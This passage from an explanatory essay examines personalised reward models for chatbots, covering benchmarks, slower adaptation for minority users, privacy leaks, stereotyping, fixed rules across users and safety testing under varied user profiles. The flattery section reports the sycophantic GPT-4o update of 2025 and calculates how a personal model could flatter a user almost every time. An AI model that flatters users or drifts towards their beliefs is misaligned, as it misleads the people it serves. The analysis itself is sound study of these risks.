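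Cai and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply for the hardest users in the Reddit data. Chance can't explain much of that drop, because each annotator had nearly 1,900 test comparisons. The gap is probably real, but a tenth of the annotators is only four people. On PRISM, training that gave extra weight to hard users raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 0.7 points, within the margin of error.

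Many other benchmarks don't use real users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three popular ones. Two construct each user's preferences from qualities of the answers, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. A method that recovers these consistent preferences may do worse with real people, whose preferences can change from day to day.

Describing the user in words has worked poorly in some tests. In Yang's audit, this hardly moved reward models towards the people described. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead has a language model write the description from the user's past choices. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a judge given such a description picked answers almost at random, achieving 1 to 2 per cent of the possible improvement. On PRISM, though, the same approach was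 about as accurate as the pooled model.

### Why minority users wait longer

A chatbot has to base its first guess about a new user on other users, which puts people in a minority at a disadvantage even if its method treats all evidence alike. Suppose again that 80 per cent of users belong to one group and 20 per cent to another. On each question the chatbot asks, 80 per cent of each group give their own group's typical answer and 20 per cent give the other group's. The table shows the probability it can assign to a user's true group after several answers typical of that group.

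| Typical answers so far | User in the majority | User in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 94% |

In the A/B/C example, the chatbot should give the compromise B until it is more than 90 per cent sure which group the user belongs to. A majority user can get A after one typical answer, while a minority user needs three to get C. Only about half of minority users would give three typical answers in a row, so the rest would wait longer.

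A model can adapt to a user after fewer answers if its questions distinguish more clearly between groups of users. If 95 per cent of each group gave that group's typical answer, two answers would be enough to identify a minority user. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies this idea to interface design by choosing the comparison that should reveal most about which earlier users a new one resembles. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to learn more from a few comparisons by predicting how the user would judge other answers, then training on those predictions. This could also reinforce early mistakes about what the user prefers.

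### Privacy, stereotypes and flattery

Collecting more data about a user should improve the predictions, but it also means more data can leak. The new Model Spec gives the example of a woman who told the model that she was pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to colleagues. The model must not reveal the pregnancy in that message. The risk is greater for agents that can send the message themselves.

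Asking for fewer comparisons doesn't necessarily protect privacy. The ranking method in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* matched VPL without any comparisons from the user, but it relied on a profile of the user's past content. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated training, in which each participant's data can stay where it is. Even then, the list of numbers describes the user, who would find it much harder to check or correct than a written note.

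A chatbot that guesses preferences from demographic groups can be wrong about both a user's group and whether the user shares that group's majority preference. Suppose 60 per cent of one group want a certain style, 60 per cent of another want the opposite, and the chatbot guesses people's groups correctly 80 per cent of the time. It then gives the right style to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 per cent of users, which is barely better than choosing at random. Real groups can be about this mixed. Ali and colleagues found that people in the same group often disagreed about toxicity. A user who gets the wrong style because of a guess about race or sex may also find it insulting, and distortion doesn't measure that harm.

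Learning from an individual's choices avoids the stereotype but can make flattery worse. Suppose 52 per cent of all choices favour a flattering answer, but one user picks it 70 per cent of the time. If the penalty is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, then under the earlier formula for optimal training, a chatbot trained on the pooled votes would flatter 69 per cent of the time, and one trained on this user's votes would flatter 99.98 per cent of the time. Ratings from the public had already contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, and a personal model would have no other users' votes to offset that user's preference for flattery.

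The calculation shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The accuracy tests don't measure that either, because they only check whether a model predicts which answer a user will pick. A model that always predicted a user would pick the answer confirming their beliefs would score well if the user usually did.

If a model adapts to a user who prefers one side of political questions, the user may gradually stop seeing the other side. A shared model isn't necessarily better, though. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models clustered in one part of the range of values, so adaptation might expose some users to answers that no model currently gives. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* commits the company to never using system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. That commitment covers only what the company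 does on purpose, and a model could still drift towards one side by learning what a user likes.

Part of the answer may be to ask users what they would want on reflection. The new Spec gives the example of someone who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can say so and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision.

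### Rules that stay the same for everyone

A preference for short or warm answers mainly affects the person who has it, so there is little reason to override it. Other requests affect people who aren't in the conversation. Someone who asks for a partner's phone PIN can't waive the partner's right to privacy, however consistently they choose answers that provide the PIN. Factual accuracy also shouldn't depend on which answers a user picks.

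OpenAI currently decides where these limits lie for its own models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. The October edition of the Spec left the "red-line" principles, the firmest commitments, unchanged.

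OpenAI is wary of going further. It argues that training models to obey or refuse instructions based on its own view of what is good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sound reason to leave many choices to users, but fixed rules also require moral judgements, and OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, since the goals in its *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A representative outside group could help to set the limits, as in the collective version of Constitutional AI.

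Whoever sets the limits, testers could check whether personalisation weakens them. They could put the same dangerous requests to a chatbot under many user profiles, with different memories, stated preferences and dialects, and require it to pass under every profile. Carmakers already face a similar rule when a car has to pass with several dummies, even if its belts adapt to the occupant. Mire and colleagues' PIN example suggests that dialect should be among the first things to vary. Testers would still have to choose the profiles, and a chatbot that passed could give an unsafe answer to a user who resembled none of them.
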